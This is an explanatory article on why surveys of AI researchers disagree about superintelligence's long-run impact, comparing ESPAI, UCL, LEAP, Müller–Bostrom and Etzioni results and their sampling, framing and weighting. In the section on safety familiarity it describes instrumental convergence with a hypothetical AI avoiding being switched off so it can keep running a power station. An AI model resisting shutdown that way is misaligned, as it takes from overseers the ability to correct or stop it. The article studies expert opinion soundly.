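# Why surveys of AI researchers disagree about the long-run impact of superintelligence

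## What the surveys ask and how far apart their answers are

Surveys about superintelligence ask people who build or study AI what very capable machines would mean for humanity. Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in most or all fields, such as a system that outdid the leading physicists, surgeons and negotiators at their own work. Polls on the subject go back at least to 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. One question was about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. Later surveys have reached thousands of researchers, and their results still look hard to reconcile.

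Two of the largest surveys show the disagreement. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. The team sorted the answers by topic and counted about 3% under existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Karanam, a member of the team, took the 3% figure as a sign that researchers are not concerned about existential risk (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

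The 5% is the probability given by the median respondent, while the 3% is the share of respondents who put existential risk ahead of every other worry. Suppose that 100 researchers all see a 5% chance of extinction but worry more about misinformation, which they regard as nearly certain. AI Impacts would report 5% and the UCL team 0%, even though all 100 agree. If instead three of them were sure of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, the UCL team would report 3% and AI Impacts a median of 0%.

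### The long-run impact question

Few surveys ask about the effects of superintelligence by name. Most ask about an earlier milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If a human electrician could still wire a house more cheaply than any machine, HLMI would not have been reached. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey required only that machines be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical human.

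HLMI is therefore an imperfect stand-in for superintelligence. In the Müller–Bostrom survey, the median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, but only 10% within two years. AI Impacts asked about machines vastly better than humans at all professions, and the medians in both 2022 and 2023 were 60% within 30 years and 10% within two. When judging the long-run impact of HLMI, some respondents probably have superintelligence in mind, while others may be picturing machines that stay close to the human level.

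Müller and Bostrom used an early version of what is now the standard question, and AI Impacts has kept nearly the same wording since 2016. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They then judge how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be, by dividing 100% among five outcomes:

1. extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing)
2. on balance good
3. more or less neutral
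4. on balance bad
5. extremely bad (for example, human extinction)

Respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive still have to say what its impact would be. The question sets no time limit, so a disaster 300 years after HLMI counts as much as one in the first decade. The fifth outcome is wider than extinction, which is only given as an example. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey used "existential catastrophe" instead of extinction.

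AI Impacts also asks a narrower question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent sees one of three versions at random. One version names human inability to control AI as the cause, and another covers only the next hundred years. In 2023 the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Grace and colleagues note that these are close to the 5% for "extremely bad", and suggest that respondents who gave a probability for that outcome mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind.

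Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has regularly put new questions to the same experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI is still a capable assistant in 2030 and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

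### From the invitation to the headline figure

Every survey has a sampling frame, the list from which its organisers choose whom to invite. For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts used everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year and whose contact details it could find. This came to around 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method. The frame excluded researchers who published only elsewhere, so an economist who studies AI but publishes only in economics journals could not be invited.

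A survey's response rate is the share of invited people who reply, so it depends on what counts as a reply. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, and 7,595 started the questionnaire, which gives the 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues report. They analysed 4,260 responses, which gives the 4% that AI Impacts cites when it compares the UCL survey's response rate unfavourably with its own 15%.

A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who do not, which statisticians call non-response bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 ESPAI but declined after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took an existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics did the same,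 the published figures would be too high, but one refusal cannot show whether they did.

Changing a question's wording can change the answers even when the thing asked about stays the same, which is called a framing effect. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and their combined answer was 17 years. It asked others for the probability of HLMI by each of a set of future years, and their answers implied 34 years.

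The organisers then have to reduce many answers to one figure, and the median and the mean can differ widely. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late dates raised the mean without changing the median.

### The main surveys side by side

Most of the surveys below went to people who publish research on AI. LEAP draws on a wider group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, chosen as the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put the panel at 339 experts, but their breakdown by profession lists 280 who had completed at least one survey. The table also includes a 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues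 (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, who asked the long-run impact question with their own definition of HLMI: machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

| Survey | Year | People invited | Replies | Type of question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 549, in four groups | 170 (31%) | Long-run impact | Mean of 18% for "extremely bad" |
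| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Long-run impact | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2,652 authors at the same two conferences | 524 (20%) | Long-run impact | Median of 2% for "extremely bad" |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | About 4,300 authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | Long-run impact; extinction or disempowerment | Median of 5% and mean of 14% for "extremely bad" |
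| ESPAI 2023 | 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Long-run impact; extinction or disempowerment | Median of 5% and mean of 9% for "extremely bad"; medians of 5% or 10% for extinction or disempowerment |
| UCL | 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 analysed (4%) | Open question on the one main worry | 3.4% for existential risk |
| LEAP | 2025 onwards; result from May–June 2026 | 4,013 experts in the sampling frame | 339 on the panel in November 2025 | Probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | Median of 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

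The figures for "extremely bad" run from 2% to 18%, but the 2% is a median and the 18% is a mean. The medians range from 2% to 5%, and the means are 18%, 14% and 9%. The 2% from Zhang and colleagues is still hard to explain, because they used the same question as AI Impacts and invited authors from the same two conferences. But their definition of HLMI was less demanding, and they had only 373 answers to this question, some from people who had already taken part in 2016.

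The LEAP figures look similar to those from ESPAI, but the LEAP question is about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Such a catastrophe is far more likely to leave survivors than to end the species, so a consistent forecaster would consider it at least as likely as sudden extinction. The LEAP question leaves out futures in which people lose control of their affairs but nobody dies, which the ESPAI question includes.

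A single survey can also support both an optimistic headline and an alarming one. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 58% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who leaned towards good outcomes, 48% still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. LEAP also produced both kinds of result in the spring of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. A few weeks later, the panel gave the 10% forecast in the table.

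### Where a gap can come from

Two surveys can report different figures for any of these reasons:

- The organisers invited different people. AI Impacts wrote to authors at a few selective venues, while the UCL team drew on anyone who had posted a preprint in one of four AI subject areas.
- Different people replied. AI Impacts paid respondents and the UCL team did not, which may have changed who took the trouble.
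- The event was different. "Extremely bad", extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity are three events, and even HLMI and the full automation of labor, which sound alike, drew forecasts decades apart.
- The answer took a different form, such as a probability, a choice from a list or a sentence in the respondent's own words.
- The organisers summarised the answers differently, with a median, a mean or the share of people above some threshold.
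- The surveys took place at different times. ChatGPT, for instance, came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI.
- The respondents really do disagree about the future.

ESPAI 2023 and the UCL survey differ on all of the first six points, so their answers, 5% and 3% respectively, are not enough to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap, or whether the two groups of researchers disagree at all.

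Comparisons are more useful when only one thing changes. AI Impacts randomly assigns different wordings to respondents, so any gap between those groups that is too large to be chance comes from the wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which helps to isolate the effect of the date. Müller and Bostrom gave the same questionnaire to four groups, one of them made up of the most cited authors in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the influence of a number the respondent has just seen) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It credits LEAP with a partial remedy, because surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell a change of mind from noise.

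Real disagreement among experts is easiest to see within a single survey. In the 2023 ESPAI, 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, and 38% gave them 10% or more. They answered the same question during the same three weeks, so differences between surveys cannot explain the spread, though hurried answers may explain some of it. LEAP's experts spent longer, a median of 44 minutes per survey, and also disagreed. Across the forecasts where experts could express their own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to uncertainty within each expert's answer.

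## Highly cited authors compared with other researchers

One response to such wide disagreement among experts is to give more weight to the most accomplished. Citation counts, which record how often other publications refer to a researcher's work, are a common measure of accomplishment. Müller and Bostrom used them to choose the TOP100, one of the four groups in their survey. Only 29 of its members replied, but their answers are much of the evidence about the views of leading AI scientists, whose support both sides have wanted in later arguments about superintelligence.

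### The four groups

The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and received the questionnaire in November 2012. Most of them did theoretical rather than technical work, and many doubted that AI would progress easily. One keynote speaker was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI.

The second group came from two conferences held in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad ability instead of skill at a single task. The first conference dealt with building AGI and the second with its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organised the second. They announced the poll at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later. Most attendees did technical work, and they shared the view that AI research should return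 to the goal of general intelligence.

The third group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom had no individual addresses for its members, so in April 2013 they wrote to the mailing list.

The TOP100 were the 100 most cited living AI authors in Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for scholarly work, based on citations over all years as of May 2013. Their email addresses came from web searches. They were older and more senior than the average academic, and many were American. A ranking over all years favours long careers, so a young researcher with one very influential recent paper would probably have missed the list. The invitation mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book on superintelligence, and asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile.

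| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |

The two conference groups replied more often, and Müller and Bostrom think this is because these groups knew who was writing to them. People from the AGI conferences received a fifth of the invitations but supplied more than two fifths of the replies. A few people who belonged to more than one group each received one questionnaire, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each of their groups, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

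### What each group answered

The table below gives medians for the dates and probabilities of superintelligence, and means for the five long-run outcomes. The means do not always add up to 100% because of rounding.

| | TOP100 | Philosophy conference | AGI conferences | Greek association | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI 10% likely by | 2024 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2022 |
| HLMI 50% likely by | 2050 | 2048 | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 |
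| HLMI 90% likely by | 2070 | 2080 | 2065 | 2093 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 5% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 90% | 55% | 75% |
| Extremely good | 20% | 17% | 28% | 31% | 24% |
| On balance good | 40% | 24% | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| More or less neutral | 19% | 23% | 12% | 20% | 17% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 17% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
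| Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | 8% | 18% | 24% | 6% | 18% |

The groups largely agreed about when HLMI would arrive. Their median dates for a 50% chance were all between 2040 and 2050. These dates leave out anyone who answered "never", which 7 people did for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. (AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary of the survey, gives the TOP100 dates as 2022, 2040 and 2075. Those are the dates for all four groups combined, so this is probably a copying error.)

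The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI. The median AGI conference participant gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, while the median TOP100 author gave 50%. On the long-run impact question, the AGI group put three times as much probability on an existential catastrophe as the TOP100 did. They also disagreed about how to reach HLMI. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain in software), and nobody in the TOP100 did.

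The AGI group gave more probability to both extremes than the highly cited authors in the TOP100 group did. It gave an extremely good outcome 28%, against 20% for the TOP100, and an extremely bad outcome 24%, against 8%. The TOP100 put most of their probability on the three middle outcomes, including 40% on "on balance good". The people from the philosophy conference were the least hopeful, giving the two good outcomes a combined 41%, compared with 60% for the TOP100 and 61% for the Greek researchers.

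### How the mix of groups changes the headline

Müller and Bostrom's abstract reports a chance of about one in three that the development turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That figure pools all four groups, so it depends on how many people from each group replied. The "extremely bad" row shows how much. Multiplying each group's average by its number of replies, and dividing by the total, gives

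(43 × 18% + 72 × 24% + 26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) ÷ 170 = 17.0%.

The paper gives 18%. Rounding could account for half a point of the difference, and some people may have skipped the question. The survey's PT-AI results page gives 19%, but its five outcomes add up to 110%, so the paper's figures are safer to use.

The same four averages give quite different results when the groups count differently:

| How the groups count | Probability of "extremely bad" |
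|---|---|
| By number of replies | 17.0% |
| All four equally | 14.0% |
| By number of people invited | 11.9% |
| Equally, without the AGI conferences | 10.7% |
| Greek association and TOP100 only, equally | 7.0% |

Giving the four groups equal weight lowers the headline figure from 17% to 14%, and also leaving out the AGI conferences lowers it to 11%. More than a third of the original figure therefore comes from the decision to include those conferences and from how readily their attendees replied. The abstract's wider category, which combines "bad" and "extremely bad", also depends on which groups are counted. It comes to 36% for the AGI group and 35% for the philosophy group, but only 21% for the TOP100 and 19% for the Greek researchers.

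None of these weightings is correct. Weighting a sample properly requires a population for it to represent, and no such population consists of philosophers of AI, AGI enthusiasts, Greek researchers and the hundred most cited authors in fixed proportions. The group averages are more informative than any figure that combines them.

Writers who used the survey have chosen different parts of it. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on risks from advanced AI, reported only the TOP100 figures in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). In those figures, top-cited AI scientists gave a 40% chance to "on balance good" and "just 8%" to existential catastrophe. The paper's abstract instead reports a one in three chance of a bad result of some kind. The blogger Scott Alexander complained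 on Slate Star Codex that the survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences". The arithmetic supports his complaint for the AGI conferences, but the complaint does not apply to the 8%, which comes only from the TOP100 group.

### How much 29 replies can show

In a group of 29, one person can move the average noticeably. If one TOP100 author had answered 100% instead of 0% for an existential catastrophe, the group's average would have been about 11% rather than 8%.

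A margin of error depends on how widely the answers were spread. Müller and Bostrom give the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, for the dates and for the probabilities of superintelligence, but not for the five outcomes. If it was 15 percentage points in the TOP100, the standard error of the average would be 15 ÷ √29, or about 2.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 14%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would run from 4% to 12%.

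The survey does not show whether highly cited authors were more or less worried than the Greek researchers, whose average was 6%. But chance would produce a gap at least as large as the 16 points between the TOP100 and the AGI group only about once in 60 surveys, even if the standard deviation was as high as 30 points in both groups.

These calculations treat the 29 as a random sample of the hundred, but they chose whether to reply. If the other 71 authors had replied and averaged 0%, the figure for the full TOP100 would be about 2%. If they had averaged 24%, like the AGI group, it would be about 19%. Neither is likely, but the replies alone cannot rule them out.

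Müller and Bostrom worried that people who consider the idea of HLMI confused would not respond. Dreyfus told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They randomly picked 17 TOP100 authors who had not replied, along with 11 people from the philosophy conference, and pressed them by personal email. Two of the 17 and one of the 11 then responded. Both TOP100 authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's average, which does not suggest that the majority who never responded expected it later. But two people are a very small sample, and the comparison covers only dates, so it has no bearing on the 8%.

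### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Three years later, another survey of senior researchers appeared to contradict Müller and Bostrom. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) send a poll to 193 of its fellows. AAAI chooses fellows for significant and sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years, so they are similar in seniority to the TOP100.

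According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll went out in March 2016 and contained one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
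| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together and wrote that 92.5% of the fellows saw superintelligence as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported this as evidence that AI experts were sceptical of Bostrom.

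Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and had then assumed that anyone who expected it after 2041 considered it harmless. Russell, one of the best-known researchers to warn about the risk, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll. Bostrom, too, thought the median dates in his own survey were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI inevitable.

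They also drew on the TOP100, where more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance to the two bad outcomes combined. This is good evidence that the group was not indifferent, but weaker evidence about existential risk, the subject of their title, because most of that probability was on the milder outcome (the averages were 13% for "on balance bad" and 8% for "extremely bad").

The two surveys hardly conflict on timing. The median TOP100 author thought HLMI would become 50% likely only by 2050, and superintelligence would come later still. It would therefore have been well under 50% likely by 2041, the end of the 25-year period in Etzioni's poll. Someone with those views would have answered "in more than 25 years", as two thirds of the fellows did.

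Of the 80 fellows who replied, 20 (25%) answered "never", while only 4% of all respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought HLMI would never become 50% likely. But Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that match a typical human in most professions, a much lower bar than outdoing the best human brains in practically every field. A researcher could consistently expect HLMI and doubt that machines will ever clear the higher bar. The 25% also has a margin of error of about nine points in either direction.

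The poll results are consistent with almost any level of concern about risk. If the 20 fellows who said "never" put the chance of catastrophe at zero and the other 60 put it at 11%, the average would be about 8%, the same as in the TOP100. The poll results would be the same if all 80 fellows put the chance at zero.

The Future of Humanity Institute reported that a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell had found the two sets of results similar. The institute was not neutral, since Bostrom led it and Dafoe was a research associate there, but readers can check Dafoe and Russell's central point by reading Etzioni's question. His published response did not dispute that he had asked only about timing. He defended the article as a source of unique data and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

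His position was closer to theirs than the headline suggested. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) quotes him as calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over a span of 50 to 100 years or more, but he objected to treating it as urgent.

### Citations and seniority in later surveys

The TOP100 and people from AGI conferences differ in much besides citations, so comparing them is a poor way to tell whether highly cited researchers answer differently. A better test is to compare the answers of more and less cited researchers within a single sampling frame.

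*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared highly cited researchers with others in the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), conducted in 2016. It used public sources such as Google Scholar to find each respondent's citation count and seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD. A regression then estimated how each characteristic was related to the number of years until the respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to be 50% likely, with the other characteristics held constant.

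Neither citations nor seniority predicted when researchers expected HLMI. One standard deviation more citations went with a forecast about 10% sooner (95% interval from about 30% sooner to 17% later), and one standard deviation more seniority went with a forecast about 10% later (15% sooner to 42% later). These percentages are converted from the logarithms in the paper, and both intervals include no effect. Where researchers had studied as undergraduates mattered far more, and those from North America expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as those from Asia. The analysis would have detected a citation effect anywhere near that size, but could have missed a modest one.

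The regression is limited evidence about the TOP100 for two reasons. It was about dates, on which the TOP100 had not stood out. Also, most of the people in the regression were far from the top of the field. Their average on the logarithmic scale corresponds to about 370 citations, and the people who did not respond to the invitation had more on average. A linear regression on mostly less-cited researchers could miss a difference that appears only among the hundred most cited in the world.

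In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues also found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad long-run outcomes. The question received 2,704 answers, so a large effect would have been hard to miss. Neither this finding nor the 2016 regression tests whether citations predict opinions about the impact of HLMI.

Comparing separate surveys gives a rough, partial indication of whether highly cited authors answer differently from other researchers. The TOP100's average of 8% for "extremely bad" is within a point of the 9% in the 2023 ESPAI, whose respondents were mostly much less cited. The 2022 ESPAI average was 14%, so the two ESPAI rounds differ more from each other than the TOP100 does from the 2023 round. But the 2023 ESPAI took place ten years after the TOP100 replied and worded the question differently. Either change could have hidden a real difference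 between the two groups or created an apparent one.

### Possible reasons for the TOP100's lower figure

The clearest difference left to explain is between the two conference groups, at 18% and 24%, and the other two, at 8% and 6%. Müller and Bostrom describe it as a split between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The label "theoretical" fits the philosophers, but they also report that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences did technical work.

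Greater expertise may not explain the TOP100's answer. If people who understand AI better see that the fears are exaggerated, the estimate should fall as citations rise. But the Greek researchers, who only had to be published to join their association, gave about the same answer as the hundred most cited authors. Citations also may not measure the relevant expertise. Muehlhauser observed that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting. Nor does being highly cited imply familiarity with the arguments about risk, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found the least concern among the experts who knew least about AI safety.

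Age seems unlikely to explain the difference either. The TOP100 were older than most academics, and people who had lived through several waves of hype might discount the latest one. But seniority made no measurable difference to predicted dates in the 2016 survey, and little difference to the estimated probability of extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 survey.

Caution explains the TOP100's answers fairly well. They gave less probability than the AGI group to both extremely good outcomes and catastrophes, as one would expect from people who distrust dramatic forecasts. They were also the least convinced that superintelligence would soon follow HLMI, and someone who expects machines to stay near the human level for decades has less reason to expect either extreme. Caution does not explain the answers of the Greek researchers, who gave the highest probability of any group to an extremely good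 outcome. Doubts about superintelligence do not explain the philosophers' answers either. The philosophers were only slightly more confident than the Greek researchers that it would arrive within 30 years, yet they thought a catastrophe three times as likely.

Having a stake in AI may lead some researchers to play down its dangers, but it does not account for the pattern across groups. People at the AGI conferences had staked their careers on the technology in question, yet they gave the highest probability of catastrophe. Individual comments were mixed. One respondent, Sam Freed, came close to admitting a bias when he wrote that he would not work on human-like AI without being "strongly optimistic" about what lies ahead. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, which collects the remarks people left at the end of the survey, has other examples of confidence from established researchers.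 The roboticist Wolfram Burgard had "no fears in this regard", and Stephen Muggleton, a specialist in machine learning, attributed the fear of AI largely to sales of books and films. But Russell, with as large a stake in AI as either of them, wrote that it was "time to grow up" and that the field needed to take itself seriously.

The philosophers and the AGI researchers had all attended a conference about the nature and future of intelligent machines, run or hosted by people who study the risks. People who think such questions matter are more likely to attend, and then more likely to answer the organisers' questionnaire. The Greek researchers and the TOP100 were selected through publications and citations, regardless of their views on the far future. This difference in selection fits the results from all four groups better than expertise, age or stake does. If it is the main reason, the TOP100's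 answer of 8% has little to do with being highly cited, and AI researchers in general would have given roughly the same answer in 2013.

The samples are too small to confirm that. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a survey would need about 400 replies from highly cited authors and 400 from others to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference between them. The TOP100 list has only 100 names, but the large surveys have enough respondents. The most cited quarter of the researchers who answered the long-run impact question in the 2023 ESPAI would be 676 people, more than 20 times as many as replied from the TOP100.

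## How specialism, workplace and knowledge of AI safety change the forecast

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the two groups recruited at conferences about intelligent machines rated a catastrophe two to four times as likely as the other two groups did. Later surveys allow comparisons by specialism, employer, place of study and familiarity with AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some of the differences are large, but their causes are much harder to identify.

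### People who work on existential risk

The highest estimates from specialists come from people who study existential risk for a living. In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only gathering of leading figures in that field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest was 5%, which was also the median answer among AI researchers in two of the three versions of ESPAI's extinction-or-disempowerment question.

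The 25% from the summit covers more than the chance that AI kills everyone. The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count too. Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be bad in itself. Another counted only futures in which people had lost control and few or none of their values survived.

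A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had recommended memos promoting those ideas. An organiser accepted the first point, given the subject of the event, but thought many attendees had answered the survey before reading the memos. The invitations probably affected the results more than the memos did, since few people who consider the risk negligible would choose a career working on it.

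An earlier survey shows how much specialists differ among themselves. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who researched the long-term effects of AI. They worked at AI companies such as OpenAI, at research institutes and at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons:

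- humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety (median 20%, mean about 30%)
- AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted (median 30%, mean about 40%)

Forty-four people replied. Extinction would qualify, but so would a comfortable future that fell far short of its potential.

On the second question, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21%. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would have been 35% instead of 40%. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI.

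Another survey of the same field at about the same time had 75 respondents, whose median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was only 10% (mean 23%). Its definition included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made the figure higher than Bensinger's. But the survey went to more policy groups and small organisations, and only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. Respondents also chose from a list of probabilities that included 14 options below 10%, whereas Bensinger's respondents could write any number. Even among specialists, the median could be 10% or 30%, depending on whom the organisers asked and how.

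### Concern before and after joining the field

Specialists might be more worried because studying the subject made them worried, or because people who were already worried chose to specialise in it. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

A survey of AI safety researchers could find a high average estimate of the risk either because worried people join the field or because people become more worried after joining. In a group of 1,000 researchers, 100 might put the risk at 30% and 900 at 3%. If half of the first group and 1% of the second move into AI safety, the new field has 59 members with an average estimate of 26%, though nobody has changed their mind. The survey average would be the same if all 1,000 had started at about 6%, and 59 had entered the field for unrelated reasons and raised their estimates to 26% because of what they learned there.

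In the first case, the 26% adds nothing to a survey of all 1,000 researchers, which would already include the worried ones. In the second, it may reflect arguments that other researchers have not considered, or the influence of colleagues who mostly present one side. Selection can also affect AI researchers in general, because someone who expects AI to end humanity may refuse to help build it.

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This difference is similarly ambiguous. Grace and colleagues point out that more thought presumably improves a prediction, but that people may also think about the subject because it already worries them. On the long-run impact question, both groups gave the same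 median, 5%, for "extremely bad".

To tell whether studying AI safety changes people's forecasts or whether people with different forecasts choose to study it, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they entered the field, or randomly assign who studies it. Researchers have tried random assignment on a small scale.

### Familiarity with safety concepts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. For instance, a system told to keep a power station running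 has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer run the station.

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which misstates the result.) Respondents also rated their agreement with a set of statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Some of the averages were:

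| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

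Safety researchers answered differently from academics and industry staff on every item, while those two groups gave similar answers. Most academics and industry staff did not dismiss catastrophic risks. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate them.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated and −0.30 with the belief that we can always turn AI off, so it accounts for about 5% and 9% of the variation in those answers. Its correlation with the belief that researchers should be concerned was only 0.09.

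A few safety researchers may have produced much of the pattern. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of the roughly 80 people who rated the statements were safety researchers. If those seven were two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 between familiarity and the belief that the risks are overstated. Familiarity might then make no difference among AI researchers who don't work on safety.

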